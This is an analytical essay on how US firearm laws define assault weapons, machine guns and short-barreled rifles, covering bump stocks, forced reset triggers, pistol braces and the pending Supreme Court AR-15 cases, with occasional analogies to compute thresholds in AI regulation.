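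In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino with rifles that had been legal to sell in California. Federal investigators found that the attackers had altered at least one of the rifles to defeat the state's restriction on magazines. On July 1, 2016, Governor Jerry Brown signed legislation that banned rifles with a listed feature unless the magazine was fixed, meaning that nobody could remove it without disassembling the action. Requiring a tool to release the magazine, as bullet-button rifles did, was no longer enough. By then Californians had been buying those rifles for a decade, so the state let owners register and keep them. It had to extend the registration deadline from the end of 2017 to the middle of 2018.

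The San Bernardino rifles also failed the home-built test. When a rifle's legal status depends on a small part that the owner can swap at home, the definition controls what shops sell but has much less effect on what a determined attacker carries.

Manufacturers could still leave off all six features, as some had done since 2000. A "featureless" AR-15 has an unusual grip and a stock of fixed length, which make it more awkward to hold. It keeps the detachable magazine and fires the same ammunition at the same rate. After 2016 this became a main way to buy a new AR-15-type rifle in California, and the legislature has not tried to stop it. The limit of 10 rounds per magazine probably restricts these rifles more than the rest of the definition does.

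California responded much faster to a gun that Franklin Armory announced in October 2019. The company said it was not a rifle, pistol or shotgun, the only types the features tests covered. In August 2020, legislators added a category for other semi-automatic centerfire guns in a bill attached to the state budget. They were helped by chance, because the state's electronic system for recording gun sales had no entry for such a gun, so dealers could transfer hardly any before the law changed. Few people had therefore bought one when the state acted, whereas bullet-button owners were numerous enough to need an exemption.

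### Massachusetts and the meaning of "copies"

Massachusetts changed which guns its assault weapon law covered without amending it. The state had adopted the 1994 federal definition, including the named guns and their "copies or duplicates", and kept it after the federal ban expired. For years, Massachusetts dealers sold AR-15-type rifles without the extra features, as dealers elsewhere had done under the federal ban. Attorney General Maura Healey's office estimated that they sold about 10,000 in 2015.

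On July 20, 2016, Healey published an enforcement notice that broadened her office's interpretation of the existing wording. A gun was a copy if its internal working parts were substantially similar to those of a listed gun, or if its receiver was the same as a listed gun's or interchangeable with it, even if the maker had removed the flash hider. The ATF had required an exact copy, but Healey looked at the parts that make the gun fire, which a maker cannot change without designing a different weapon. The notice took effect the same day, after a rush of buyers, and Healey said she would not pursue people who had bought such guns earlier.

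Gun owners and dealers objected that an official had created a crime by announcing it, after the state had tolerated the sales for almost two decades. Courts were mostly unreceptive. In April 2018, in *Worman v. Healey*, federal judge William Young upheld the ban and rejected the claim that "copies or duplicates" was too vague to enforce. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the ban in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

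In 1994, however, another federal appeals court struck down a broadly worded ordinance in Columbus, Ohio, because owners could not tell which guns it meant. The ordinance covered a listed gun's "slight modifications or enhancements", nearly the phrase in California's 1989 act. Healey's notice was clearer because it specified which parts to compare.

An attorney general can reinterpret a law quickly, but the next one can withdraw the reinterpretation just as easily. In 2024, eight years after Healey's notice, the Massachusetts legislature wrote a version of her two tests into the statute. For AI rules, the closest equivalent would be a regulator's guidance on which compute counts toward a threshold. It could also take effect quickly, and it would face the same complaint if it reversed a reading that companies had relied on.

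### The two cases before the Supreme Court

All of these rulings left open whether the Constitution allows a state to ban AR-15-type rifles, however it defines them. *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026) challenges a ban in the Illinois county that includes Chicago. The case is now called *Khaya v. Cook County* because the lead plaintiff withdrew, and the Supreme Court has joined it with *Grant v. Higgins*, from Connecticut. The question before the justices is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess "AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles". They will therefore also have to consider which rifles are similar, the problem that California and Massachusetts have struggled with.

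Both laws cover guns by name and by feature. Cook County's names more than 100 rifles, and also covers any semi-automatic rifle that can take a magazine of more than 10 rounds and has a feature such as a folding stock, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court to Decide Fate of State and Local Gun Bans*. Connecticut first restricted these guns in 1993, and tightened its law in 2013 and 2023. The 2013 change followed the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, where a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff in under five minutes with an AR-15-type rifle. The rifle had been bought legally despite the 1993 law.

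The lower courts upheld both bans on different grounds. *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the Chicago appeals court relied on its earlier finding that AR-15s resemble military rifles, which the Second Amendment does not protect. The New York appeals court, which refused to suspend Connecticut's law while the suit continued, cited a national tradition of regulating novel weapons especially suited to criminal violence.

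### The common-use test

The challengers' argument comes from *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 decision that struck down Washington's handgun ban. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Second Amendment protects weapons "in common use at the time" for lawful purposes, because members of the founding-era militia brought their own guns from home. Governments could still restrict "dangerous and unusual weapons". In *Caetano v. Massachusetts*, a 2016 case about stun guns, the Court made clear that common use means use today, so a weapon does not lose protection for being modern. In 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, it told judges to uphold a gun law only if it fits the country's historical tradition of regulation.

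The AR-15 seems safe from a ban under this test. In a 2025 statement quoted in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Cert Alert*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Americans own an estimated 20 to 30 million AR-15s and that 41 states allow them. Peter Patterson, who argued for the challengers, said the rifles rank second in sales among all types of firearm.

Justice Stephen Breyer raised the main objection in his *Heller* dissent. If someone invents a highly dangerous new weapon, he wrote, legislatures "had better ban it immediately", because they lose the power to do so once it becomes popular. The test limits future law based on what existing law has allowed people to buy. Dorf (2026), in *Will the Supreme Court Really Announce a Right to Possess Assault Rifles?*, notes that the *Heller* majority did not reply to Breyer's objection.

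Machine guns are the standard example. Civilians lawfully own more than 100,000 of them, and in *Caetano* Justice Samuel Alito concluded that stun guns were widely owned, citing a figure of about 200,000. The two weapons differ much less in number than in legal treatment. Machine guns are rare at least partly because Congress has taxed and registered them since 1934 and has barred private buyers from acquiring new ones since 1986. If Congress had waited, they might now be in common use.

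The AR-15's history closely fits Breyer's objection. Redesigned versions stayed on sale throughout the federal ban, and they count toward the total that now supports a constitutional right. The ban's narrow definition may therefore have helped prevent later legislatures from banning these rifles, as well as failing to reduce their number, although most of the growth came after the ban expired. A popularity test also penalizes a state for waiting to see what harm a product does, as California did for ten years with the bullet button.

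According to Balls & Strikes' *The Conservative Justices Think Lawmakers Should Be Powerless to Stop School Shootings* (2026), a critical commentary, Chief Justice John Roberts asked Patterson whether a state could ban a rifle before many people had bought it. Patterson said it could not, because an arm "does not have to earn" its status. Roberts replied that in that case common use "doesn't seem to make much sense." Patterson's answer avoids the circularity, but it makes his main evidence, sales figures, irrelevant.

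He then suggested that "common" might refer to the common people and what they accept as suitable for lawful use. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked how a court would find that out, and said judges usually treat legislation as evidence of what people want. A state's ban would then be evidence that its people do not accept the weapon. The challengers' better reply is that voters in one state can't define a right that belongs to individuals everywhere, and that millions of purchases are some evidence that a gun has ordinary uses.

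Justice Sonia Sotomayor questioned the arithmetic, saying that fewer than a third of the 350 million Americans own any gun. Even if nobody owned more than one AR-15, 20 to 30 million of them would mean that 6 to 9 percent of Americans had one, and many owners have several. She also asked how often anyone has fired one in self-defense, and thought the number was very small. Patterson answered that most owners say they keep the rifle for defense. The Court has never specified whether to count guns, owners or uses, or what total to compare them with, so the test is less precise than it appears.

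Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a test that does not depend on how many people own a weapon. As Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finds Reasons Why Connecticut Can't Ban AR-15s* (2026) describes it, a weapon would be protected if it is a "linear descendant" of one that historically served both self-defense and the militia. This would remove the race between legislatures and manufacturers, but it would require a rule for when a descendant has changed too much, since the military M-16 also descends from old rifles.

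The common-use test does not apply to AI as law, because it interprets an amendment about arms, but there may be a practical parallel. A rule adopted after many businesses depend on a kind of model would probably cost more and meet more opposition than an earlier one, though this is an inference from the gun cases.

### How dangerous is too dangerous

Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended the bans, asked the Court to drop popularity as the deciding question. She argued that a legislature may ban an "unusually dangerous" weapon, one whose technical capabilities make it "an outlier compared to other arms" (Reason, *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans*, 2026). She said that AR-15s have more range and wounding capacity than semi-automatic pistols and are closer to machine guns, which *Heller* said governments could ban.

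Justice Elena Kagan found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology for being extremely dangerous. She raised the example of grenade launchers with Solicitor General John Sauer, who argued for the Trump administration in support of the challengers. Under his theory, she said, people who wanted grenade launchers could have them and Connecticut would have to allow it. Sauer replied that to be protected, a weapon must be in common use for lawful purposes, which grenade launchers are not. That test would let states ban grenade launchers today, but it leaves open whether they could still do so if the launchers sold well.

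Justice Amy Coney Barrett said that nearly everything Prelogar cited to show that AR-15s are dangerous would "translate right over to semiautomatic handguns", which *Heller* protects. Alito also asked how courts should rank guns by danger. Range and wounding capacity, which Prelogar relied on, distinguish AR-15s from pistols reasonably well, since a typical AR-15 bullet leaves the barrel at more than twice the speed of a typical pistol bullet. They distinguish AR-15s less well from hunting rifles, many of which fire heavier and more powerful rounds and which no state proposes to ban. To rank the AR-15 as more dangerous than both, defenders of the laws have to combine power with rapid fire and large magazines. That combination may describe the danger fairly, but it is hard to turn into a legal line because each of the properties also exists in legal guns.

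Crime data support ranking either handguns or assault weapons as more dangerous, depending on whether one counts total deaths or mass shootings. Bragg cites figures showing that rifles of all kinds were involved in 3 percent of recorded gun murders and non-negligent manslaughters in 2024, and handguns in 53 percent. (In many of the remaining cases police did not record the type of gun.) The challengers used this pattern to argue that handguns are the deadlier weapon. But assault weapons were present in about 30 percent of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023, and the bans were written to prevent such attacks. Someone ranking AI models by danger would also have to choose between the harm a model does in everyday use and the worst single event it could make possible, since a model could rank high on one and low on the other.

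### What the Court may decide

Reporters who watched the two-hour argument disagreed about the likely result. Reason counted five justices who seemed inclined to strike down the bans: Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh, Gorsuch and Barrett. *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans* (Ford, 2026) describes the Court as generally skeptical of the bans, but Roberts and Barrett as unwilling to embrace the challengers' reasoning. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) also describes a close division. Dorf, who wants the bans upheld, sees at least a small chance that they will be. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh had all signaled interest in the issue or sympathy for the challengers before the argument, so the challengers probably need only Roberts or Barrett to join them.

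Barrett worried about what legislatures could still do if the challengers won. Patterson said they could still pass red flag laws, which let a judge order guns removed from a dangerous person, provided the procedure is fair. He also accepted restrictions on carrying guns and on violent felons, and perhaps special rules for schools. Barrett went further, suggesting that governments might "regulate the heck out of" the rifles as long as they did not ban them, and Kagan took up the idea as a possible compromise.

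Under that compromise, a state's definition of an assault weapon could still trigger duties such as registration or training, as compute thresholds trigger duties in most AI laws. There would be less incentive to design around the definition, because buyers could get the standard rifle by meeting the duties. Makers would still have some reason to sell versions that avoid the duties, and sales of those versions would depend on how heavy the duties were.

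The breadth of the ruling could matter as much as which side wins. Kris Brown, president of the gun control group Brady, told Bragg that a narrow ruling might protect the AR-15 because of its popularity and leave other restrictions alone, while a broad one might set a standard that magazine size limits would not meet. For states that want to reduce the harm from mass shootings, losing the magazine limits would probably be worse than losing the features tests, because gunmakers have complied with those tests so easily. Close to a dozen states, including California, are waiting for the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finally takes on the rifle bans*. The Court should issue it by summer 2027.

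## Bump stocks and the definition of a machine gun

A machine gun, unlike a semi-automatic rifle, keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger back. The federal definition, which dates from 1934, covers any weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot", without reloading by hand, "by a single function of the trigger". It also covers a weapon that someone can readily restore to fire that way, the receiver of such a weapon, and parts made to convert an ordinary gun into a machine gun.

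The core of the definition describes how a gun fires, with no list of models or features and no measurement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor traced its wording in her dissent in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court case that decided whether a bump stock makes a rifle a machine gun. The president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase "function of the trigger" at a congressional hearing in 1934. Shooters fired some machine guns of that period by pulling a trigger and others by pushing a button, and "function" could cover both.

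For decades, simple tricks generally failed to get around the phrase "single function of the trigger." In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a defendant's argument that his gun had no trigger because it fired with a switch. In 2003 another court held that a rifle had become a machine gun when its owner rigged a motor to work the trigger.

### Why people wanted a substitute

The ATF's *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), the rule that banned bump stocks, traces the demand for them to the 1986 ban on new machine guns for private buyers, which fixed the supply and steadily raised prices. The high prices encouraged inventors to look for ways to make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun without meeting the legal definition of one. They began sending such devices to the ATF for classification in 1988, and the agency received many more after the federal assault weapons ban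 expired in 2004, often for rifles the ban had covered.

Each legal bump stock undermined the law's purpose more than a stripped-down AR-15 did under the 1994 ban. The AR-15's buyers gave up a bayonet mount that few of them needed, while bump stock buyers wanted rapid fire, which Congress had restricted. Makers had good reason to ask the ATF whether a device was legal before selling it, because possessing an illegal machine gun carries up to ten years in prison.

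### The ATF's letters, 2002 to 2017

In bump firing, the shooter uses the rifle's recoil to help work the trigger. A bump stock makes this much easier by letting the rifle slide back and forth while the trigger finger stays in place. The trigger still moves for every shot, but the rifle fires in one continuous burst.

In 2002 the ATF examined the Akins Accelerator, an early bump stock that used a spring. It decided that the device was legal because "a single function of the trigger" meant a single movement of the trigger. In 2006 the agency reinterpreted the phrase to mean a single pull by the shooter, and one pull of the trigger on a rifle with this device started a burst at about 650 rounds a minute. The agency told owners they could keep the device if they removed the spring. The inventor sued, and two federal courts upheld the new reading.

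Other companies then sold bump stocks without a spring, which require the shooter to push the rifle forward with the free hand. The ATF approved these in ten letters between 2008 and 2017. In 2010, it told the manufacturer Slide Fire that the company's stock had "no automatically functioning mechanical parts or springs", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *ATF Explains Bump Fire Stock Approval*. When a congressman asked for a ban on all bump stocks, the ATF (2013) replied that it had no authority to restrict devices like Slide Fire's, because the shooter had to keep supplying input for each shot.

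Bump stocks were therefore legal as long as they had no spring, and anyone who read the 2006 ruling could see this. The ATF classed the springless versions as accessories, so they carried no serial numbers and customers could buy them without a background check.

### The reversal after Las Vegas

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel room fired several hundred rounds into a concert crowd within minutes, killing 58 people and wounding about 500. He had fitted his rifles with bump stocks. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices, but none became law.

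The ATF banned bump stocks by rule instead. In February 2018 President Trump directed the Justice Department to propose the rule, and the final version appeared that December. It defined "single function of the trigger" as a single pull "and analogous motions", and classified bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. The agency estimated that companies had been making about 62,000 a year, but owners handed in only about 965. Others presumably destroyed theirs, and nobody knows how many people kept them.

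Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted bump stocks banned, had warned that the ATF lacked the authority and that only legislation would work. The agency's own letters were the obvious evidence against it. In 1998 it had tightened the import rule for rifles successfully, but there the statute rested on the loose phrase "sporting purposes". The machine gun statute gave it much less room, because Congress had written the definition itself. (The ATF later reversed its reading of pistol braces too, and that rule also failed in court.)

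### The trigger or the shooter

Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks under protest and sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, interpreted "function of the trigger" as the physical movement that makes the gun fire. On an AR-15 the trigger must move back to release a shot and forward again before it can release another. A bump stock speeds up that cycle without removing any step, so each shot still takes a separate function of the trigger. Thomas wrote that a rifle with a bump stock is no more a machine gun than a rifle fired by someone with "a lightning-fast trigger finger".

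He also argued that even if the whole burst counted as one function of the trigger, the rifle would not be firing "automatically", because the shooter must push forward on the front grip with the right amount of force. He compared the rifle to the Ithaca Model 37, an old shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds down the trigger and keeps working the pump by hand. The ATF had never treated that shotgun as automatic.

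Sotomayor read "a single function of the trigger" as a single act by the shooter, because a trigger is what a person uses to start a gun firing. With the military's M-16, the shooter pulls the trigger once and keeps pressing backward on it, while with a bump stock the shooter pulls once and keeps pressing forward on the gun. Both get continuous fire from one act and steady pressure, and she saw no reason why the direction of the pressure should matter. She also quoted testimony by the NRA's president that used "a single pull of the trigger" and "a single function of the trigger" interchangeably.

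Thomas's second reason is the weaker of the two, since an M-16 also stops firing when the shooter stops pressing the trigger. His best argument was that skilled shooters can bump fire an ordinary AR-15 without a device. If one trigger pull plus forward pressure makes a rifle a machine gun, every AR-15 might be one, a conclusion neither the ATF nor the dissent accepted. Sotomayor answered that bump firing by hand takes strength and skill, which the device replaces. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and the statute provides no way to measure it.

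The law firm Skadden's briefing *Prequel to Loper Bright Shows What Decisions May Look Like* (2024) notes that both sides worked closely from the statute's words. *Loper Bright*, the ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies, came two weeks later. An agency that wants to change its reading of a statute must now persuade judges that the new reading is the best one, which is hard if it has spent ten years defending the old one.

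### Testing both readings against the purpose

Congress passed the 1934 act because gangsters were using machine guns to rob banks and kill rivals. The rates of fire that the justices and the ATF cited give an idea of how well each reading serves the act's purpose.

| Gun | Rounds per minute | Machine gun under federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | about 60 | No |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | up to 180 | No |
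| AR-15 with a springless bump stock | 400–800 | No, since *Cargill* |
| Rifle with the Akins Accelerator | about 650 | Yes, according to the ATF since 2006 |
| M-16 in automatic mode | 700–950 | Yes |

The dissent has much the better argument about the law's purpose. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. Sotomayor cited a long-standing presumption against reading a law in a way that makes it easy to evade, and she quoted a seller's boast that its stocks were the closest thing to fully automatic fire that was still legal. Thomas replied that his reading did not make the law useless, because it still covered every traditional machine gun. But that reasoning would excuse almost any loophole, because very few loopholes make a law completely useless.

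The majority's reading has the advantage of being predictable, because someone who faces prison can examine the gun to find out whether its trigger moves once or many times. The reading also matches what the ATF had told owners of springless bump stocks for a decade, though the agency had given different reasons. The majority left spring-driven devices out of its ruling, but its account of the trigger closely resembles the one the ATF adopted in 2002 and abandoned in 2006. If courts apply that account strictly, the Akins Accelerator might become legal too.

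Thomas noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. That would have covered bump stocks, but in the table the same unmodified AR-15 fires three times as fast in expert hands, so a legal limit would need a standard shooter or a test machine. One of the bills introduced after Las Vegas covered devices designed to "accelerate the rate of fire" of a semi-automatic rifle. That wording would have been hard to design around, but people could argue that it also covered the lighter triggers that many target shooters install.

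The 1934 law defines a machine gun by function, but only by the function of the trigger, so it could cover a button or a motor but not a bump stock. A button only changes how the shooter starts the burst, whereas a bump stock produces a similar burst by working the trigger again for each shot. By inference, the closest parallel in AI is a compute threshold, since a developer who reaches the same ability with less training compute stays outside the rule, as the bump stock maker Slide Fire did. A test of ability would avoid that problem, but its result would depend partly on who runs the test, as it would with a limit on rate of fire.

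Alito wrote that Congress could amend the law, and perhaps would have done so already if the ATF had kept to its earlier interpretation. This is plausible but impossible to check, since bills on bump stocks had already stalled before the ATF issued its rule. Several states passed their own bans after the shooting, and *Cargill* did not affect those bans because it interpreted only the federal statute.

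### Forced reset triggers

A forced reset trigger is a replacement trigger that returns to its firing position faster than a normal one, so the shooter can fire again sooner. Rare Breed Triggers sold about 100,000 of its FRT-15 model after December 2020, at just under $400 each, according to Gun Tests' *DOJ, ATF Give in on Forced Reset Triggers*. The ATF found in tests that the device could match or exceed the M-16's rate of fire. In 2021 the agency classified it as a machine gun, because the gun keeps firing while the shooter maintains steady backward pressure on the trigger.

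Two federal courts disagreed about whether Rare Breed's device was a machine gun. In September 2023 a judge in New York ordered the company to stop selling it while the government's case continued. In July 2024 a judge in Texas threw out the ATF's classification in *National Association for Gun Rights, Inc. v. Garland* (available on FindLaw). The same two experts testified in both cases, and in Texas the parties agreed on how the device worked and disagreed only about what the word "function" meant.

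Unlike the New York judge, the Texas judge could rely on *Cargill*. He reasoned that the trigger moves forward and back for every shot, and that the gun malfunctions if the shooter holds the trigger all the way back. A true machine gun fires only while the trigger stays back. He therefore found that each shot needed its own function of the trigger, and that the rate of fire was irrelevant under the statute.

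*Cargill* had not quite settled the status of forced reset triggers, which Cargill's own lawyer had told the justices were among the "harder cases". A bump stock needs a push from the shooter's other hand, but a forced reset trigger, like an M-16, needs only pressure from the trigger finger. The majority's second reason, that a bump stock needs extra input from the shooter, is therefore much weaker here, and the Texas ruling depends almost entirely on the first. The ATF still argued on appeal that *Cargill* supported its view of these devices.

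No appeals court decided the question, because the government settled with Rare Breed. The Department of Justice (2025) announced the settlement in May 2025, ending the Texas and New York cases and a third one in Utah. The ATF agreed to return triggers that it had seized or that owners had surrendered, except those involved in criminal cases or forfeitures, and to stop enforcing the machine gun law against the devices the settlement covered. Rare Breed promised not to design such triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against copies that might threaten public safety. Patents are an odd way to protect public safety, since each covers one design and a competitor may find another.

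The promise about pistols was also narrower than the announcement suggested. Smoking Gun's *Rare Breed AK-47 and MP5 Forced Reset Triggers in Production* quotes wording that covers handguns whose magazine loads into the grip. A pistol with its magazine in front of the trigger, like the TEC-9, would apparently fall outside it. The 1994 assault weapons ban had treated that layout as a sign of a more dangerous pistol.

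More than a dozen states and Washington, D.C., sued to stop the government from returning the triggers. They dropped the case in April 2026 because the government had kept a promise not to return any to those states, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026). The definition of a machine gun had not changed since the New York ruling, but the same device had gone from contraband to a lawful product, and the government was mailing it back to owners in other states.

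In May 2026 the ATF removed its 2018 additions from the regulations, leaving the wording of the statute. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect immediately and without public comment because the agency was only carrying out *Cargill*. The ATF offered to return surrendered bump stocks to their owners. In 2018 it had counted $198.9 million in lost sales over ten years as a cost of the ban, and it now counted $204.9 million in renewed sales as a benefit of ending it. Neither total includes a value for deaths or injuries. The rule does not decide whether spring-driven bump stocks are machine guns, and the ATF will rely on the statute and court decisions for those.

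### Conversion parts and the pistols that accept them

Another clause of the 1934 act, as amended, has held up much better. It treats any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun as a machine gun itself, even if nobody has installed it. It covers the small devices known as Glock switches or auto sears. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Forced-Reset Triggers*, a switch can make a Glock pistol fire much like the Glock 18, a fully automatic model.

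A Glock switch remains illegal after *Cargill* because a pistol fitted with one meets even the majority's definition of a machine gun. The shooter pulls the trigger once and holds it, and the pistol keeps firing. Thomas acknowledged in his opinion that an auto sear does this for a rifle. Sotomayor argued that the conversion clause also covered bump stocks, but that clause covers a part only if the converted gun is a machine gun, so it excludes a device that leaves the gun outside the main definition.

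The clause works well against splitting a machine gun into separately legal parts. Without it, a dealer could sell a legal pistol to someone who had bought a legal conversion device elsewhere, and no crime would occur until the buyer put them together. The words "solely and exclusively" keep the clause from covering ordinary springs and screws. It works less well against homemade devices, which are cheap and can be made on 3D printers. They also fit in a pocket, so the effectiveness of a ban on possession depends on how likely police are to find them.

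California has therefore restricted the pistols themselves. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 bars dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols that a person can easily convert with such a device, starting in July 2026. It defines them partly by the design of an internal part, so a manufacturer can get around the law by changing that part. But if the new design is harder to convert, the change achieves what the legislature wanted, which removing a bayonet mount did not. A comparable AI rule would depend on how easily someone can strip the safeguards from a model after its release, though no gun case shows whether such a rule would work for software.

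Gun owners object that the California law takes a common pistol away from lawful buyers because criminals alter it. The objection also has legal force, because Glocks are among the best-selling handguns in the country and *Heller* protects handguns in common use.

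## Pistol braces and the 16-inch rifle barrel

The 1934 act sets special rules for rifles with a barrel under 16 inches. The owner must register the gun and ask the ATF before taking it to another state, and failing to do so can bring ten years in prison. These rules don't apply to a pistol with a barrel of the same length.

The barrel measurement has caused little dispute, but the word "rifle" has, because the act limits it to weapons "intended to be fired from the shoulder". An AR-15 with a 10-inch barrel and a shoulder stock is a short-barreled rifle. Without the stock it is a pistol, even if every other part is the same. A maker who wants to sell a short AR-15 without the paperwork therefore has reason to argue about what the back end of the gun is for, rather than about the barrel's length. A compute threshold that applies only to "general-purpose" models could lead to similar disputes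 over which models count as general-purpose, though that is an inference.

### Why the law has a barrel line

The gangsters Congress had in mind in 1934 also liked sawed-off shotguns, which were easy to hide and deadly at close range. In *Mock v. Garland*, an appeals court ruling on braces, Judge Jerry Smith (2023) recounts that the first draft of the act covered pistols and revolvers, shotguns with barrels under 16 inches, and any other concealable gun. The barrel limit made sense in that draft because a criminal could otherwise avoid pistol registration by sawing down a long gun.

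Congress then took pistols out of the bill and left the shortened long guns in. This is probably why federal law now controls a cut-down rifle more tightly than a smaller, more easily hidden pistol. Courts have also suggested that Congress considered shortened long guns unusually destructive as well as concealable. The 1934 act set the barrel-length threshold at 18 inches, and Congress lowered it to 16 for rifles in 1960.

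The act also imposed a $200 tax on each gun, roughly the price of a machine gun at the time and about $4,500 in today's money. Congress never raised it, so by the 2010s the tax deterred few people. The wait, which gun owners put at many months to a year, was a bigger nuisance. Some states banned short-barreled rifles. The tax on these rifles has been zero since January 2026, but they must still be registered.

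### The first brace and the letters that followed

In November 2012 the company now known as SB Tactical sent the ATF a brace, a cuff that straps the back of a heavy pistol to the shooter's forearm. The company said it would help people with disabilities shoot with one hand. One of its first users was Richard Cicero, a veteran who had lost his right arm and leg in Afghanistan. The ATF replied within three weeks that the brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. But the cuff sits where a shoulder stock would, so a shooter can also press it against the shoulder.

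The ATF then changed its position several times on whether that mattered, though the statute stayed the same. In March 2014 it wrote that it did not classify a weapon by how an individual used it. In October it wrote that use could change the classification. In a public letter in January 2015, it told anyone who intended to use a brace as a stock to register the gun and pay the tax first. In 2017 it wrote that "incidental, sporadic, or situational" firing from the shoulder was not a problem if the owner had left the brace in its approved form.

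Some of the ATF's decisions were sensible. It rejected a braced pistol with a forward grip, because a forward grip is useful only to someone shooting with two hands. It rejected another design whose straps were too short to go around an arm. But each letter covered one sample from one applicant, and others had to guess what it meant for them. SB Tactical advertised its braces as "ATF compliant" when the agency had evaluated only two of the twenty the company sold.

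Nobody knows how many people bought braces. The ATF estimated that companies made 3 million to 7 million braced guns between 2012 and 2021. A letter from the Office of Senator Cassidy (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service estimate of 10 million to 40 million braces. Gunmen used braced pistols to kill nine people in Dayton, Ohio, in 2019 and ten in Boulder, Colorado, in 2021. Apart from mass shootings, there is little evidence of harm. The ATF had identified about 63 braced guns in criminal investigations since 2015, which it considered an undercount. By comparison, there are about 17,700 gun homicides a year.

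### From a scoring worksheet to six factors

In June 2021 the ATF proposed replacing the letters with Worksheet 4999, a form that any owner could fill in. It resembled the points form the agency already used to decide whether a gun was "sporting" enough to import. The draft (ATF, 2021) gave a cuff no points if it wrapped fully around the arm, 1 if it wrapped partway and 2 if it did not wrap at all. Length of pull, the distance from the trigger to the back of the brace, earned no points below 10½ inches, 1 point up to 11½, 2 points up to 12½, and so on. A gun with 4 points in either of the two main sections would be a rifle.

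More than 237,000 people and groups commented, and about 92 percent of the comments were hostile. Form letters made up 44 percent of the hostile comments and 90 percent of the friendly ones. Critics said the form was too complicated, penalized some features twice, and still required judgment in places, such as whether a brace was "based on" a known stock design. But the ATF had publicly scored three guns to show how the form worked, and one of them, an AR-type pistol with a small brace called the SB-Mini, qualified as a pistol.

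The ATF dropped the worksheet. The final rule, *Factoring Criteria for Firearms With Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2023), took effect on January 31, 2023. Under it, an examiner first asked whether the back of the gun had "surface area" that allowed someone to fire it from the shoulder. If so, the examiner weighed six factors: weight or length, length of pull, the type of sight, whether the gun needed the rear surface to work, the maker's marketing, and how people in general were likely to use the gun.

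The agency expected about 99 percent of braced pistols to count as rifles. Its published slideshows had 67 photographs of guns that counted as rifles and no examples of braced pistols that didn't. The pistol with the SB-Mini, which had passed the worksheet 19 months earlier, was apparently among the rifles.

Owners had until May 31 to register the gun without paying the tax, fit a longer barrel, permanently alter or dispose of the brace, or hand in or destroy the gun. The rule was confusing enough that the ATF's director misstated it, telling a House committee that an owner could detach the brace at home and keep both parts. About 250,000 people applied to register, accounting for at most 8 percent of the braced guns in circulation. Nobody counted how many owners removed the brace instead.

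### Two examiners and one gun

Suppose a company sells an AR-type pistol with a 10-inch barrel and a cuff that wraps partway around the forearm. The cuff has a flat back, so two examiners agree that there is surface area for shouldering the gun and go on to the six factors in the second step.

| Factor | The invented gun | Examiner who finds a pistol | Examiner who finds a rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
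| Weight or length | 5½ pounds, 27 inches | Lighter and shorter than an ordinary AR-15 | Much like a registered short-barreled AR-15 |
| Length of pull | 12 inches | Shorter than a typical fixed rifle stock | Within the range of an adjustable rifle stock |
| Sight | Red dot with a removable magnifier | The dot works at arm's length | The magnifier works only close to the eye |
| Rear surface needed for the gun to work | A tube the gun needs, inside a cuff it does not need | The tube would reach the shoulder anyway | The cuff adds surface |
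| Marketing | The maker shows one-handed shooting; a brace seller shows shouldering | The maker's own advertising counts most | The rule includes indirect marketing |
| Likely use | Online videos show both, mostly shouldering | Videos are not a fair sample | They are the best evidence there is |

The rule allowed both examiners' readings because it gave its factors no weights and did not specify how many were enough. On the worksheet, both would have given this gun 2 points for length of pull and 1 for the cuff, and could have disagreed only on the remaining lines.

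The example exaggerates the chances of the examiner in the third column, who would seldom have won if 99 percent of braced pistols were going to be classified as rifles. The ATF had in effect decided that nearly all braced pistols were short-barreled rifles. Saying so in one sentence would have been much clearer, but the agency would then have had to explain openly why ten years of letters had been wrong.

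### What the courts objected to

Lawsuits began the day the rule was published. A federal judge in Texas refused to block the rule in March 2023, but in May an appeals court protected the people who had sued from it, and in November another Texas judge suspended it nationwide. On June 13, 2024, the first judge vacated the rule, canceling it for everyone.

The appeals court objected to the procedure. An agency must let the public comment on roughly the rule it ends up adopting, and people who had commented on a points-based worksheet could not have foreseen a test without points. Smith wrote that the worksheet gave owners an objective basis for disagreeing with the ATF, whereas the final rule let the agency weigh "six opaque factors on an invisible scale". If the comments showed that the worksheet was unworkable, he added, the ATF should have published the new test and asked for comments again.

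In *Mock v. Garland* (2024), the Northern District of Texas adopted this reasoning and vacated the rule. The court also found that the ATF had not adequately explained why it was reversing a position it had held for nearly a decade, and that the six-factor test was "impermissibly vague".

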